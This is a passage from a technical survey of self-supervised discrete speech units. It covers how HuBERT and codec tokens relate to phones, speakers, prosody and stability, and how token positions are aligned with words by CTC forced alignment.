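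The best score in practice is probably below 1. Hsu and colleagues also tested labels from a speech recogniser trained on transcripts, using 8,976 categories based on letters and their neighbours. These labels scored 0.809, compared with 0.704 for 500 clusters from the ninth layer of the second-round HuBERT. English spelling is an imperfect guide to sounds, so 0.809 isn't a strict upper limit, but 0.704 looks better compared with 0.809 than with 1. The sixth-layer clusters that scored 0.686 in the other experiment scored 0.637 in this one, so a difference of a few hundredths between experiments shouldn't be treated as strong evidence.

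Sicherman and Adi counted units against TIMIT's hand-timed labels. Their V-measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Units | HuBERT | CPC | MFCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.49 | 47.30 | 8.57 |
| 100 | 45.48 | 48.45 | 8.73 |
| 200 | 46.64 | 47.74 | 8.96 |
| 2,000 | 43.32 | 44.06 | not tested |

HuBERT's score was highest with 200 units and CPC's with 100. Sicherman and Adi attribute the lower scores with more units to redundancy, meaning that several units stand for the same sound. This is plausible, but the larger codebook may still be more informative about phones. If the phone labels have an entropy of 5 bits and all units occur equally often, HuBERT's scores correspond to about 2.9 bits of information about the phone with 200 units and 3.5 bits with 2,000.

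The assumption that units are used equally often is roughly right. Labrak et al. measured how evenly units occur in clean audiobook speech, on a scale where 100% means all units occur equally often. HuBERT's units scored 91.9% with a codebook of 250 and 79.7% with one of 5,000, so k-means still finds differences by which to divide speech when the codebook is very large. English has roughly 40 phonemes, so a codebook of 2,000 has about 50 units per phoneme, and most of the differences among those 50 must be unrelated to phoneme identity.

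Labrak et al. also plotted the whole unit-to-phone table instead of giving only a score. They used forced alignment on a clean audiobook test set to calculate the share of each WavLM unit's time that falls on each phoneme. The plots for 125 and 250 units have a dark diagonal with few marks far from it. The match is especially clear for silence, some vowels, and consonants such as s, f and m, while similar vowels tend to share units. The overall pattern is the same at both sizes, but with 250 units each phoneme has a more specific set of units.

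They call this quantitative evidence but give no purity or mutual information figure. The diagonal also depends partly on presentation, since it appears only if somebody sorts the columns by phoneme. The plots support a general correspondence between units and phonemes, but they can't show how reliable it is.

### Units for parts of phones and for families of phones

Several units can share a phone partly because the sound changes within the phone. To pronounce a t, a speaker blocks the air completely and then releases it in a burst, which produces a short silence followed by noise. Wells, Tang and Richmond (2022), in *Phonetic Analysis of Self-supervised Representations of English Speech*, examined HuBERT's units separately for different classes of phone and found that the units correspond to events smaller than a phone. Plosives, such as p, t and k, tend to receive a sequence of units that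 reflects the closure and the release.

For example, a t that lasts 80 milliseconds covers four frames, and its units might be 18 18 45 45. Merging the repeats gives 18 45, which is still two tokens for one phone. The silent part of a t, called the closure, sounds much like that of a p or a k, so unit 18 would probably occur in all three. Unit 18 would then have low phone purity even if it marked closures perfectly.

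In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech*, Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues (2023) measured how widely each phone spreads over the units. They used TIMIT with 40 phone categories, leaving out silences and closures. Their units were the entries in the built-in codebooks of wav2vec 2.0 and its multilingual relative XLSR, so the exact figures don't carry over to HuBERT's k-means units. The measure of spread is the entropy of a phone's distribution over a model's 640 entries, which would be 0 if the phone always received the same entry.

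The average entropy was 3.97 bits for wav2vec 2.0, which is as uncertain as an even choice among about 16 entries. XLSR's average was lower, at 3.52 bits, but this doesn't mean its entries match phones more closely, since only 24.2% of them occurred, compared with 56.6% for wav2vec 2.0. No phone had an entropy of 0, which Abdullah and colleagues take as confirmation that phones and units don't match one to one. However, each frame receives one entry from each of two codebooks, so if both count, even a phone that always received the same pair would have an entropy of 1 bit, not 0. The conclusion still holds, because f, one of the more consistent sounds, had 2.75 bits in XLSR and 3.41 in wav2vec 2.0.

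Vowels had higher entropy than consonants (4.28 bits versus 3.78 in wav2vec 2.0). Abdullah and colleagues point out that vowels vary more with stress, neighbouring sounds, speaker and dialect.

They also compared the phones' distributions with each other using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no units in common. The closest match to g was k in both models, and the closest to the "sh" sound was "ch". In wav2vec 2.0, the divergence between two phones correlated at 0.63 with the number of phonetic features on which they differ. The correlation was 0.77 among vowels and 0.47 among consonants. A confusion between units is therefore more likely to turn one sound into a similar sound than into an unrelated one, especially for vowels.

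### How neighbouring sounds affect a unit

Speakers begin to form one sound before they finish the previous one. The lips are already rounded during the s of "soon" but not the s of "seen", so the two s sounds differ slightly. This overlap is called coarticulation, and it affects any encoder that is sensitive to acoustic detail, even one that processes only 25 milliseconds at a time.

A HuBERT unit can also depend on the rest of the recording, because the transformer combines information from all of it. Two frames with identical audio can get different vectors if the surrounding speech differs, and clustering may then give them different units. Replacing one word in a recording may therefore change units outside that word.

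Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for information about neighbouring phones in a single frame. They took the middle frame of each phone and grouped the frames by whether the previous phone was voiced, which means that the vocal folds vibrate. Subtracting one group's average vector from the other's gives a direction for voicing in the previous phone:

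$$v^{-1}_{\text{voicing}} = \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{previous phone voiced}] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{previous phone unvoiced}].$$

They did the same for seven other features, such as whether a sound is nasal, and for positions from two phones before to two phones after. In WavLM, directions for the same feature at different positions were close to perpendicular, so a frame's vector can represent a voiced phone after an unvoiced one without confusing the two. The difference vectors were longest for the current phone, shorter for its immediate neighbours, and shortest two phones away. In TIMIT, the similarity to these directions changed at phone boundaries, not at a fixed distance in time. The separation between positions was roughly the same in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and for recordings of words in 95 languages that were not in the encoders' training data.

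These results concern continuous vectors, but they suggest an explanation for the many units per phone. If the current, previous and next phones contribute perpendicular parts to a vector, the squared distance between two frames is roughly the sum of three differences:

$$\lVert v - v' \rVert^2 \approx \lVert \Delta_{\text{current}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{previous}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta_{\text{next}} \rVert^2.$$

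Two frames of the same phone differ little in the first part but can still differ in the other two. A small codebook has so few reference vectors that it mostly separates frames by their largest differences, which usually come from the current phone. With a larger codebook, k-means can reduce the remaining distances by splitting a phone according to its neighbours. Choi and colleagues didn't test this on units, so it remains a hypothesis.

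Sicherman and Adi tested how far a unit's sound depends on its neighbours. They replaced the neural decoder with a lookup table of short pieces of real audio, joined the pieces together, and ran a speech recogniser on the result. With 100 HuBERT units and one piece of audio per unit, the recogniser got 57.5% of the characters wrong. With a separate piece for each combination of a unit and the units before and after it, the error rate fell to 6.3%, close to the 4.4% for a neural decoder.

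The second table has room for far more pieces of audio, which would help in any case. The program also copied the original audio whenever a combination wasn't in the table yet, but this happened only 0.75% of the time. The experiment is still good evidence that a unit has no single sound of its own. Sicherman and Adi also conclude that one phoneme can receive different units in different contexts, but the test doesn't show this directly. With 200 units, one piece of audio per unit gave an error rate of only 19.9%, which is consistent with larger codebooks already separating some of these contexts. But the table kept the first piece it found for each unit, so chance may explain part of the difference.

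Older speech recognisers handled coarticulation by dividing each phone into stages and making separate versions for different neighbouring phones. *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) describes self-supervised units as closer to these contextual phone states than to linguistic units. It tested whether this matters by fine-tuning an encoder to classify phonemes. Even a few hours of labelled speech made the encoder's vectors depend much less on context, and a language model trained on the resulting units outperformed one trained on standard units. The new units require labelled speech, but the improvement is consistent with Lakhotia and colleagues' suggestion that a language model using standard units has to learn which ones are equivalent.

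### The ABX test

The ABX test checks whether two sounds can be told apart, and it doesn't require assigning a phone to every unit first. A and X are two recordings of the same sequence of sounds, such as "bag", and B is a recording of a different sequence, such as "beg". A comparison is correct if X is closer to A than to B. An error rate of 0% means perfect discrimination, and 50% is chance level (*A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, 2021).

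Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, define the success rate for a set $C$ of such triples as

$$D = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(a,b,x)\in C}\left(\mathbb{1}[d(a,x) < d(b,x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}[d(a,x) = d(b,x)]\right),$$

where $d$ is a distance and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. A tie counts as half a success. Recordings of different lengths are not directly comparable frame by frame, so the program first stretches them in time to find the best match.

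For units, the distance between two frames can simply be 0 if their numbers match and 1 if they don't. Suppose X is 12 40 40 7, A is 12 40 7 and B is 12 33 7. Stretching A's 40 over two frames makes A identical to X, so their distance is 0. Neither 40 in X has a match in B, so the distance between X and B is 2. X is closer to A, so the test succeeds. If B were also 12 40 7, the result would be a tie. Ties are more common with units than with continuous vectors because clustering removes small differences.

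In the standard ABX test, all three recordings are by one speaker, or X is by a different speaker from A and B. With 50 units, Sicherman and Adi's HuBERT units had an error rate of 7.2% for one speaker and 8.9% across speakers. With both 100 and 200 units, the rates were 5.8% and 7.5%. Going from 100 to 200 units therefore brought no gain on the ABX test either.

Sicherman and Adi then tried to remove redundant units. They turned units into speech, converted the speech back into units, and recorded which pairs of units often swapped. Starting with 2,000 clusters, they merged the closest ones, giving priority to those pairs. With 200 units left, the error rate across speakers was 6.1%, compared with 7.5% for ordinary k-means. Most of this gain may come from clustering in two stages, since running k-means again on the 2,000 reference vectors gave 6.4% without using the swaps. At 50 units, this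 simpler method did better than the one that used swaps.

Units can have a low ABX error without being phonemes. Poli and colleagues note that the standard test keeps the neighbouring sounds the same in all three recordings, as in "bag" and "beg". A codebook that used a different unit for the same vowel in every combination of neighbours could pass with no errors, although it would have no single unit for that vowel. *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023) describes a stricter version that compares isolated phonemes, whatever sounds surrounded them, and *MauBERT* (2025) also distinguishes the two conditions. In the stricter version, the vowel of "bag" has to be closer to the vowel of "cat" than to the vowel of "ten". The vectors for an isolated phoneme still contain some information about its neighbours, because the encoder has already mixed it in.

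The software can also affect the score. Poli and colleagues found that the widely used Libri-Light implementation of the test always cut the last frame from each recording's representation.

### "Pseudo-phonemes" and "semantic tokens"

Researchers often describe self-supervised units as pseudo-phonetic, and Poli and colleagues cite strong ABX scores and high mutual information as evidence. "Phonetic" is a fair description because the units are far more informative about phones than MFCC clusters are, and similar sounds tend to share units.

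Calling the units "pseudo-phonemes" is a stronger claim. The phoneme p covers both the p of "pin" and the p of "spin", from closure to release. A unit that worked like a phoneme would also have to cover the whole sound, whatever the neighbouring sounds. HuBERT's units often cover only part of a phone, and the evidence on context suggests that they also vary with the neighbouring sounds. Even with 500 units, knowing the unit leaves about 30% of the uncertainty about the phone.

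Abdullah and colleagues found two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other, one reporting a strong correspondence between units and phonemes and the other describing units as smaller than phones. The two are compatible if the first is about guessing the phone from the unit and the second is about guessing the unit from the phone. The phone is often easy to guess from the unit, but the reverse is much harder because the unit also depends on the part of the phone, the neighbouring sounds and the voice. A researcher can therefore use a unit's most common phone as a rough label, preferably with its percentage, but can't expect to find every occurrence of a phoneme by searching for one unit.

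The name "semantic token" is harder to defend. If the units reflected meaning, those for "couch" should be more like those for "sofa" than those for "coach". *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic* compared pairs of synonyms with pairs of words that sound nearly the same, and found that the encoders' vectors were consistently more similar for the words that sounded alike. The comparison used continuous vectors for whole words rather than discrete units, but clustering can't add meaning that the vectors lack.

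The name "semantic tokens" distinguishes these units from the acoustic tokens of codecs. HuBERT's units are a better starting point for learning words and grammar than EnCodec's tokens, but that doesn't give any single unit a meaning, just as letters of the alphabet are useful for learning words and grammar without having meanings of their own.

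## What else do the units carry, and how stable are they?

Lakhotia and colleagues' decoder would produce the same reader's voice even if the units contained every detail of another speaker's voice. So the single voice in their output is not evidence for the common assumption among researchers that clustering keeps the words and discards information about the speaker.

In *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, Yeh and Tang (2024) point out a more general problem with judging units by the speech rebuilt from them. A decoder can add details that the units lack, and the speech recogniser that scores the result makes its own errors. Yeh and Tang therefore tested the units directly.

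### Information that is present but hard to extract

A representation can contain information that is hard to extract. Yeh and Tang use "completeness" for how much information a representation contains and "accessibility" for how easily that information can be extracted. They measure accessibility with probes, small networks that learn to predict a property, such as the phone, from frozen vectors or units.

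A log Mel spectrogram shows why the two differ. It records the energy in 80 frequency bands for every frame, which is enough for many speech systems. But a probe that used the spectrogram got 37.3% of phones wrong, while one that used only HuBERT's unit numbers got about 23% wrong, because HuBERT has already largely sorted the audio by speech sound. The comparison somewhat favours HuBERT, because its units also reflect the surrounding speech, which a single spectrogram frame doesn't contain.

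To estimate completeness, Yeh and Tang ask how well a network can reconstruct the spectrogram $X$ from a representation $R$. The mutual information $I(R;X)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the spectrogram once the representation is known:

$$I(R;X) = H(X) - H(X \mid R) \geq H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x \mid r)].$$

$H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the spectrogram before the representation is known, so it is the same for every representation. Nobody can calculate $H(X \mid R)$ exactly, because that requires the true probability of each spectrogram given each representation, so the network supplies an approximate probability $q$. No approximation can do better on average than the true probabilities, which means the right-hand side never exceeds the true information. If $q$ is a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, the bound is highest when the mean squared error is lowest.

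A low error therefore proves that information is present, but a high error may only mean that the network was too weak to find it. For example, the error was 54.2 from HuBERT's ninth layer and 52.8 from its twelfth. HuBERT computes the twelfth layer from the ninth and can't add information about the audio, so the ninth must contain at least as much, and the network failed to find some of it.

Clustering made a much larger difference. With 1,024 k-means units in place of the ninth-layer vectors, the error rose from 54.2 to 91.6.

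### The speaker is in the units, and the phone is in what they leave out

Yeh and Tang then examined what k-means discards. They subtracted from each vector the reference vector of its unit, and ran the same probes on the original vectors, the units and the residuals left by the subtraction. One probe identified phones, another estimated pitch, and a third did speaker verification, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Speaker verification is scored by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same speaker, and is 50% for guessing.

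| HuBERT layer 9 | Phone error | Pitch error | Speaker-verification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 7.3% | 41.0 Hz | 6.5% |
| Units | 23.4% | 72.9 Hz | 21.5% |
| Residuals | 8.3% | 41.7 Hz | 7.3% |

The last column gives some support to the usual claim, since the speaker error more than triples when units replace vectors. Much of the information that identifies a voice seems to be gone, or at least inaccessible. A better probe might still find it, but Yeh and Tang report that stronger probes had trouble recovering the lost performance.

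But the phone error also more than triples, so clustering made both kinds of information harder to extract by about the same factor. An error of 21.5% is still far better than guessing. The probe could use up to 12 seconds of speech, or 600 units, so each unit needs to carry only a little information about the speaker. Some of the clues may come from accent and speaking rate rather than the sound of the voice.

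Phones and speakers can both be identified from the residuals almost as well as from the original vectors. This is stronger evidence against the idea that clustering separates words from speakers, because if it did, speakers should be easy to identify from the residuals and phones hard. A likely reason is that 1,024 reference vectors can only roughly approximate vectors of 768 numbers, so most of the detail remains after the subtraction.

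In the fourth layer, clustering did raise speaker error proportionally more than phone error. Speaker error rose from 4.4% to 18.8%, while phone error rose from 11.6% to 29.8%. Even so, the fourth-layer units identified speakers better than the ninth-layer units, because the fourth-layer vectors contained more speaker information before clustering.

A unit can easily carry information about both the phoneme and the speaker. Suppose men's s sounds mostly get unit 14 and women's mostly get unit 92. Both units reliably stand for s, so a purity score would be high, but the units for a few s sounds would be enough to guess the speaker's sex. Differences between voices may partly explain why a large codebook has dozens of units per phoneme.

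### Pitch, emphasis and emotion

Prosody is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. Merging repeated units removes most of the timing, but papers disagree about whether the units keep the rest. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) suspected that the papers disagreed because most of the tests depended on another trained system, such as a voice converter. They artificially changed the prosody of TIMIT recordings and counted how many units changed. The four encoders they tested, HuBERT, ContentVec, data2vec and emotion2vec, all learned without transcripts.

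Raising the pitch of a single word by 15% changed about 5.9% of that word's tokens with 100 units from HuBERT's tenth layer, and 9.4% with 2,000 units. For emotion2vec, which was trained partly on emotional speech, the figures were 11.3% and 12.5%. The units respond to pitch, but most of the word's tokens stay the same.

Onda and colleagues also raised the pitch of the whole sentence by 15%. The chosen word's audio was the same as when only that word was raised, but fewer of its HuBERT tokens changed. The difference was larger for loudness, where amplifying the whole sentence changed almost nothing. They conclude that most of these encoders respond more to how a word stands out from its surroundings than to its absolute pitch or volume. A simple explanation for the loudness result is that the encoders normalise the signal internally, which cancels any change that affects the whole recording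 equally.

Running k-means on emotional speech instead of ordinary audiobooks made HuBERT's tokens more sensitive to pitch, with 7.1% changing instead of 5.9%, and made them differ more between speakers. This would be expected if pitch and voice are mixed together in the vectors, since moving the cluster boundaries to capture one also captures some of the other.

These experiments count changes in the tokens, but as Onda and colleagues acknowledge, a change doesn't mean that pitch can be recovered from the tokens. Yeh and Tang used a probe to estimate pitch from tokens, and its typical error was 72.9 Hz, which is large given that human voices mostly lie between about 80 and 300 Hz.

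Losing pitch is more serious in languages that use it to distinguish words. In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" can mean "mother" or "horse" depending on its tone. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) tested units on Mandarin and Yorùbá and found that they encode tone less reliably than consonants and vowels, so the units don't fully preserve words in these languages.

Naber, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Discrete Speech Tokens of Spoken Language Models*, looked for gender and emotion in the tokens of two text-to-speech systems, CosyVoice2 and SparkTTS. They compared how often each token occurs for male and female speakers, trained classifiers to predict gender from tokens, and examined how gender appears in particular phones. Their code, released by DigitalPhonetics as *SpeechTokenProbing*, by default tests the classifiers on speakers not in the training data, so a classifier can't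 succeed by memorising individual voices.

CosyVoice2 and SparkTTS tokens both encode gender, but in different forms. The signal in CosyVoice2 was more consistent across collections of recordings, and between the tokeniser's output and the tokens the system generates. In SparkTTS, the signal was more related to pauses and prosody. The results for emotion were weaker and less consistent. This may be partly because the recordings are of people reading aloud and probably contain little strong emotion.

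CosyVoice2's tokeniser was trained with transcripts, as part of a speech recogniser, but its tokens evidently still carry the speaker's gender. A transcript is the same whether a man or a woman reads it, but nothing in the training penalises tokens for containing more than the words.

### Measuring whether the same speech gets the same units

A text tokeniser always gives the word "cat" the same token in the same written context. In *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022) tested whether units are similarly stable by altering recordings in ways that leave the words intact. They changed the speed by up to 20%, shifted the pitch by up to four semitones (a third of an octave), simulated the echo of a room, and added background noise.

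To compare the units before and after, they use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. They merge repeated units first, because slower speech should produce longer runs of the same unit and this shouldn't count as a change. If $u(x)$ is the merged unit sequence for recording $x$, $g(x)$ is the altered recording and $T_x$ is the number of frames in the original, the unit edit distance over a collection $D$ is

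$$\text{UED} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{\text{Lev}\big(u(x),\, u(g(x))\big)}{T_x}.$$

(The printed formula omits the division by $|D|$, but the reported scores only make sense as averages.)

For example, suppose eight frames of a recording have these units:

> 12 40 7 63 5 21 9 2

A slower version has ten frames:

> 12 12 40 33 7 18 5 21 9 2

Merging the two 12s leaves nine units. Inserting 33 after 40 and replacing 63 with 18 turns the original into the slower version, so the distance is 2. Dividing by eight frames gives 25%. Comparing the sequences position by position would find six mismatches out of eight, because the insertion shifts every unit after it.

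For units from HuBERT, Gat and colleagues measured the following distances, in per cent.

| Units | Speed | Pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.6 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
| 100 | 42.0 | 48.7 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 200 | 45.6 | 53.1 | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| 500 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 39.7 | 36.5 |

These are large changes for recordings that contain the same words. Real sequences contain repeats, so they have more frames than merged units, and the share of merged units that changed may be higher than the figures in the table.

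Larger codebooks were less stable under all four alterations. More reference vectors divide the same space into smaller regions, so a small shift is more likely to move a frame across a boundary. The 500-unit codebook, which gives the most information about the phone of any in this table, is therefore also the least stable.

Stability also depends on the encoder, and no encoder was the most stable in every test. WavLM was trained on recordings with added noise, and with 500 units its distance under noise was 33.2%, slightly lower than HuBERT's. But a change of speed altered 64.3% of its units, compared with 50.6% for HuBERT.

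Real speakers differ in all of these ways at once. Onda and colleagues took TIMIT sentences that several people had read and compared the units for every pair of readings, after merging repeated units. With HuBERT's tenth layer, the average difference was 41.3% with 100 units and 56.3% with 2,000. Comparing only speakers with the same regional accent hardly reduced it. The differences were smaller for data2vec, at 26.0% and 39.9%. ContentVec, whose training was meant to remove information about the speaker, had differences of 39.5% and 53.5%, only slightly lower than HuBERT's, although its units were much more stable when Onda and colleagues changed the voice artificially. Tests that change the voice artificially can therefore make a tokeniser look more independent of the speaker than it is.

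### Do transcripts make tokens more stable?

*StableToken* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten tokenisers under several kinds of synthetic and real noise. This table shows some of the results. Its scores are comparable only with each other, because Gat and colleagues used different recordings and noise levels.

| Tokeniser | Learned from transcripts? | Codebook size | Average unit edit distance |
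|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT units | No | 500 | 20.2% |
| SpeechTokenizer, first codebook | No | 1,024 | 26.7% |
| SpeechTokenizer, eight codebooks | No | 1,024 each | 62.1% |
| Mimi, eight codebooks | No | 2,048 each | 53.4% |
| S3, 25 tokens per second | Yes | 4,096 | 26.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | Yes | 16,384 | 31.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | Yes | 6,561 | 38.7% |

None of the three tokenisers trained with transcripts was as stable as HuBERT's units. Transcript training therefore doesn't guarantee stability, though this comparison doesn't show that it reduces stability, because those tokenisers also have much larger codebooks. Song and colleagues explain that a recogniser is trained only to get the final text right. If noise turns token 812 into token 3,090, and the second half of the recogniser has learned to decode both as part of the same word, the transcript is still correct and training doesn't penalise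 the change.

### Codec tokens depend on where a recording starts and stops

The scores for SpeechTokenizer suggest that the later codebooks of a codec are much less stable than the first. Liu, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern without altering the audio in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024). They encoded a whole recording, cut out a 0.2-second piece, encoded it by itself, and counted how many of its tokens matched those from the whole recording.

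EnCodec gave the same token only 40.5% of the time with eight codebooks, and 61.5% for its first three. The figure was 14.7% for SpeechTokenizer over all eight codebooks and 6.9% for another codec, FunCodec. The encoders combine each frame with its neighbours, so removing the neighbours changes the result. A piece this short has a large share of its frames near a cut, which probably makes the mismatch worse than for a whole word.

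Liu and colleagues attribute the poor consistency of later codebooks to the fine acoustic detail they encode. Residual quantisation may add to the problem, because a change in the first token gives the second codebook a different error to encode, which can in turn change the error left for the third. The rebuilt audio can still sound the same, because different sets of codebook entries can add up to nearly the same vector.

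### Making the tokens more stable

Gat and colleagues kept HuBERT frozen and replaced the nearest-vector rule with a small network. They trained this network to output, from an altered recording, the units that k-means gave the original. They then repeated the procedure with the new network's units as the targets. With 500 units, the distance fell from 50.6% to 36.5% for changes of speed and from 58.9% to 40.8% for changes of pitch.

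A codebook with a single unit would have a perfect edit distance of 0, so Gat and colleagues also ran the ABX test. The error rate across speakers fell from 7.0% to 5.7%, which means the new units distinguished sounds better as well as being more stable. *DC-Spin* (2024) reports even lower edit distances from a method designed only to make units independent of the speaker. But it lists Gat and colleagues' scores under different types of distortion than their own paper does, so the detailed comparison is unreliable.

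Song and colleagues' tokeniser, StableToken, has five branches that each produce a 13-digit binary number for every frame. The final token takes the majority value for each digit. In one case, the correct token was 3485, but noise led the branches to produce 3485, 3517, 3517, 3485 and 3357. Three of the five are wrong, but 3517 differs from 3485 in only one binary digit and 3357 in only one other, so the majority is right for every digit and the final token is 3485. During training, a minority of the branches receive noisy audio, and a penalty pushes all five towards agreement. StableToken's average distance was 10.2% in the comparison above. However, it learns from transcripts, so it isn't a remedy for the instability of units learned without labels.

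Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, do without transcripts and try to remove the voice before clustering. They match frames of the same sound across 251 speakers and arrange each speaker's matched vectors in a table $X_k$. They then look for one table $C$ that all the speakers share and a transformation $S_k$ for each speaker, such that

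$$X_k \approx C S_k.$$

$C$ should then contain what the speakers have in common. A linear formula estimates $C$ for new speakers, and k-means runs on the estimate. The decoder gets the voice separately, from a reference recording. Under noise, the resulting tokeniser, Facto, had about half the edit distance of the tokenisers it was compared with. By design, $C$ contains pitch as well as speech sounds, so two readings with different intonation can still get different tokens.

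Greater stability helped text-to-speech more than it helped language models learn words. Text-to-speech models had a word error rate of 2.7% with Facto's tokens, compared with 3.6% and 4.5% with those of two other tokenisers at 12.5 tokens per second. But when Van Niekerk and colleagues trained small speech-only language models on 6,000 hours of speech, the model with Facto's tokens gave real words a higher probability than invented ones 61.0% of the time, and the other two scored 60.0% and 61.6%. Unstable units can't be the main reason why speech-only models have trouble learning words, at least at this scale.

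For codecs, Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for giving the same piece of audio different vectors when it was encoded alone and in context. They also trained the encoder to ignore small phase changes that people can hardly hear. With eight codebooks, 71.0% of the tokens then matched with and without context, as did 88.8% of those in the first three codebooks.

### What a difference between two sequences can mean

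Suppose a researcher wants to find the units that distinguish "the capital of France" from "the capital of Spain". She has one recording of each, by two different people, and 45% of the units differ. Most of that difference probably has nothing to do with the countries, because with a vocabulary of 100 HuBERT units, about 41% of the units would differ even if both people read the same sentence. She needs to know how much the units vary between recordings of the same words before she can attribute any difference to the words.

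Using one speaker removes part of the problem, but the speaker may still say the second sentence faster or stress a different word. A synthetic voice gives more control, but changing the country can still alter the units of the words around it. Cutting "France" out of its recording and encoding it separately doesn't solve this either. Liu and colleagues showed that codec tokens change when the surrounding audio is removed, and HuBERT's transformer draws on even more of that audio.

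The same uncertainty affects how we interpret a model's behaviour. If a speech language model answers a question correctly for a man and incorrectly for a woman, it may be responding to gender information in the tokens. Or the tokeniser may have encoded her words as units that were rare in the model's training data, so that the model misrecognised the question without using any information about gender. These explanations need different fixes, and we can't tell them apart from the answers alone. A first step would be to record many speakers of each gender asking the same question, then check whether the errors correlate with gender or with unusual units.

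## How can units be mapped back to words?

No table gives the word for each unit or short string of units, so a speech language model's input can't be read by looking it up. One reason is that a word covers several units and nothing marks where it begins. A table would have to list whole strings, and a great many for each word, because a word's units change with the neighbouring words, the speaker and the speed of speech. Some strings would also fit several words, such as "two" and "too", which sound the same and can be distinguished only by the rest of the sentence.

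Using a lookup table of audio pieces, Sicherman and Adi found that even mapping units to sounds works badly if the mapping ignores context. Storing a separate piece for each length of a unit helped, but with 100 HuBERT units, a speech recogniser still got 26.6% of the characters wrong when transcribing the resulting audio.

Researchers map units back to words indirectly. They align the units with a known transcript, turn the units back into audio and transcribe it, or train a model to translate the units into text.

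### Aligning units with a known transcript

A researcher who already knows the words in a recording only needs to find when the speaker says each one. Modica and colleagues did this to locate the subject of each spoken prompt in their factual-recall experiment. They used forced alignment with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a way of training a speech recogniser on transcripts that don't include letter timings. For every frame, a CTC network outputs a probability for each letter and a probability that the frame adds no new letter.

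The program first rewrites the transcript in the network's alphabet, changing "0" to "zero" and "%" to "percent", and puts a boundary character between words. A large version of HuBERT, fine-tuned on transcribed speech, then computes the letter probabilities. Spirit LM's units come from a different network.

The next step is to find the most probable way to spread the letters over the frames. Thirty letters can start in 150 frames in more than $10^{31}$ ways, far too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by building up the answer from shorter pieces. Let $B_j(t)$ be the probability of the best alignment of the first $j$ letters with the first $t$ frames, and let $p_t$ stand for the network's probabilities at frame $t$. Then $B_j(t)$ is the larger of two products:

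$$B_j(t) = \max\big(B_{j-1}(t-1)\,p_t(c_j),\;\; B_j(t-1)\,p_t(\text{no change})\big).$$

In the first product, letter $c_j$ starts in frame $t$. In the second, it started earlier and continues. (Modica and colleagues describe the entries as log-probabilities, in which case the products should be sums.)

For example, suppose someone says "no" in four frames. The last two columns contain the values of $B$.

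| Frame | p(N) | p(O) | p(no change) | Best for "N" | Best for "NO" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

In frame 3, the O can start, with a probability of 0.48 × 0.7 = 0.34, or continue from frame 2, with a probability of 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.03. The program keeps the larger value and records which option it chose. After the last frame, it traces these choices back from the bottom right entry. The N started in frame 1 and the O in frame 3, so the N covers frames 1 and 2, and the O covers frames 3 and 4. The program then groups the letters into words and gives each word a start frame, an end frame and an average probability.

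The program finds a best path even when the transcript doesn't match the recording, so a low average probability is a useful sign that something is wrong. Modica and colleagues also checked the alignment by inspecting the stretches of audio assigned to each word.

### From seconds to token positions

Frame numbers have to become times before they can become token positions. If the recording has $M$ samples and the aligner divides it into $T$ frames, each frame covers $M/T$ samples. Multiplying a frame number by $M/T$ and dividing by the sample rate gives a time in seconds. Modica and Landin (2025), in *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, then multiply by the tokeniser's rate $r$, rounding the start down and the end up:

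$$\text{start} = \lfloor s_{\text{start}} \cdot r \rfloor, \qquad \text{end} = \lceil s_{\text{end}} \cdot r \rceil.$$

Suppose a speaker says a name from 0.62 to 1.13 seconds into a recording, and the tokeniser produces 25 tokens per second. The name starts at 0.62 × 25 = 15.5, which rounds down to 15, and ends at 1.13 × 25 = 28.25, which rounds up to 29. If the end marks the first position after the name, as is usual in programming, the name covers positions 15 to 28, counting from 0.

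Rounding outwards captures the whole name but also some of the surrounding speech. Token 28 covers 1.12 to 1.16 seconds, and only the first quarter of that belongs to the name. If the next word starts at 1.13 seconds, the formula assigns it token 28 as well, so an experiment that alters the name's tokens would also alter part of the next word. Spirit LM's input also begins with a marker for speech, so the researcher has to shift every position to account for it.

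### Merged repeats break the conversion

The conversion works only if the sequence has a constant number of tokens per second. Spirit LM's tokeniser produces 25 per second, but Nguyen and colleagues merge repeated units before the language model receives them. Their decoder has a module that predicts how long each merged unit should last in new speech, but it can't recover the timing of the original recording.

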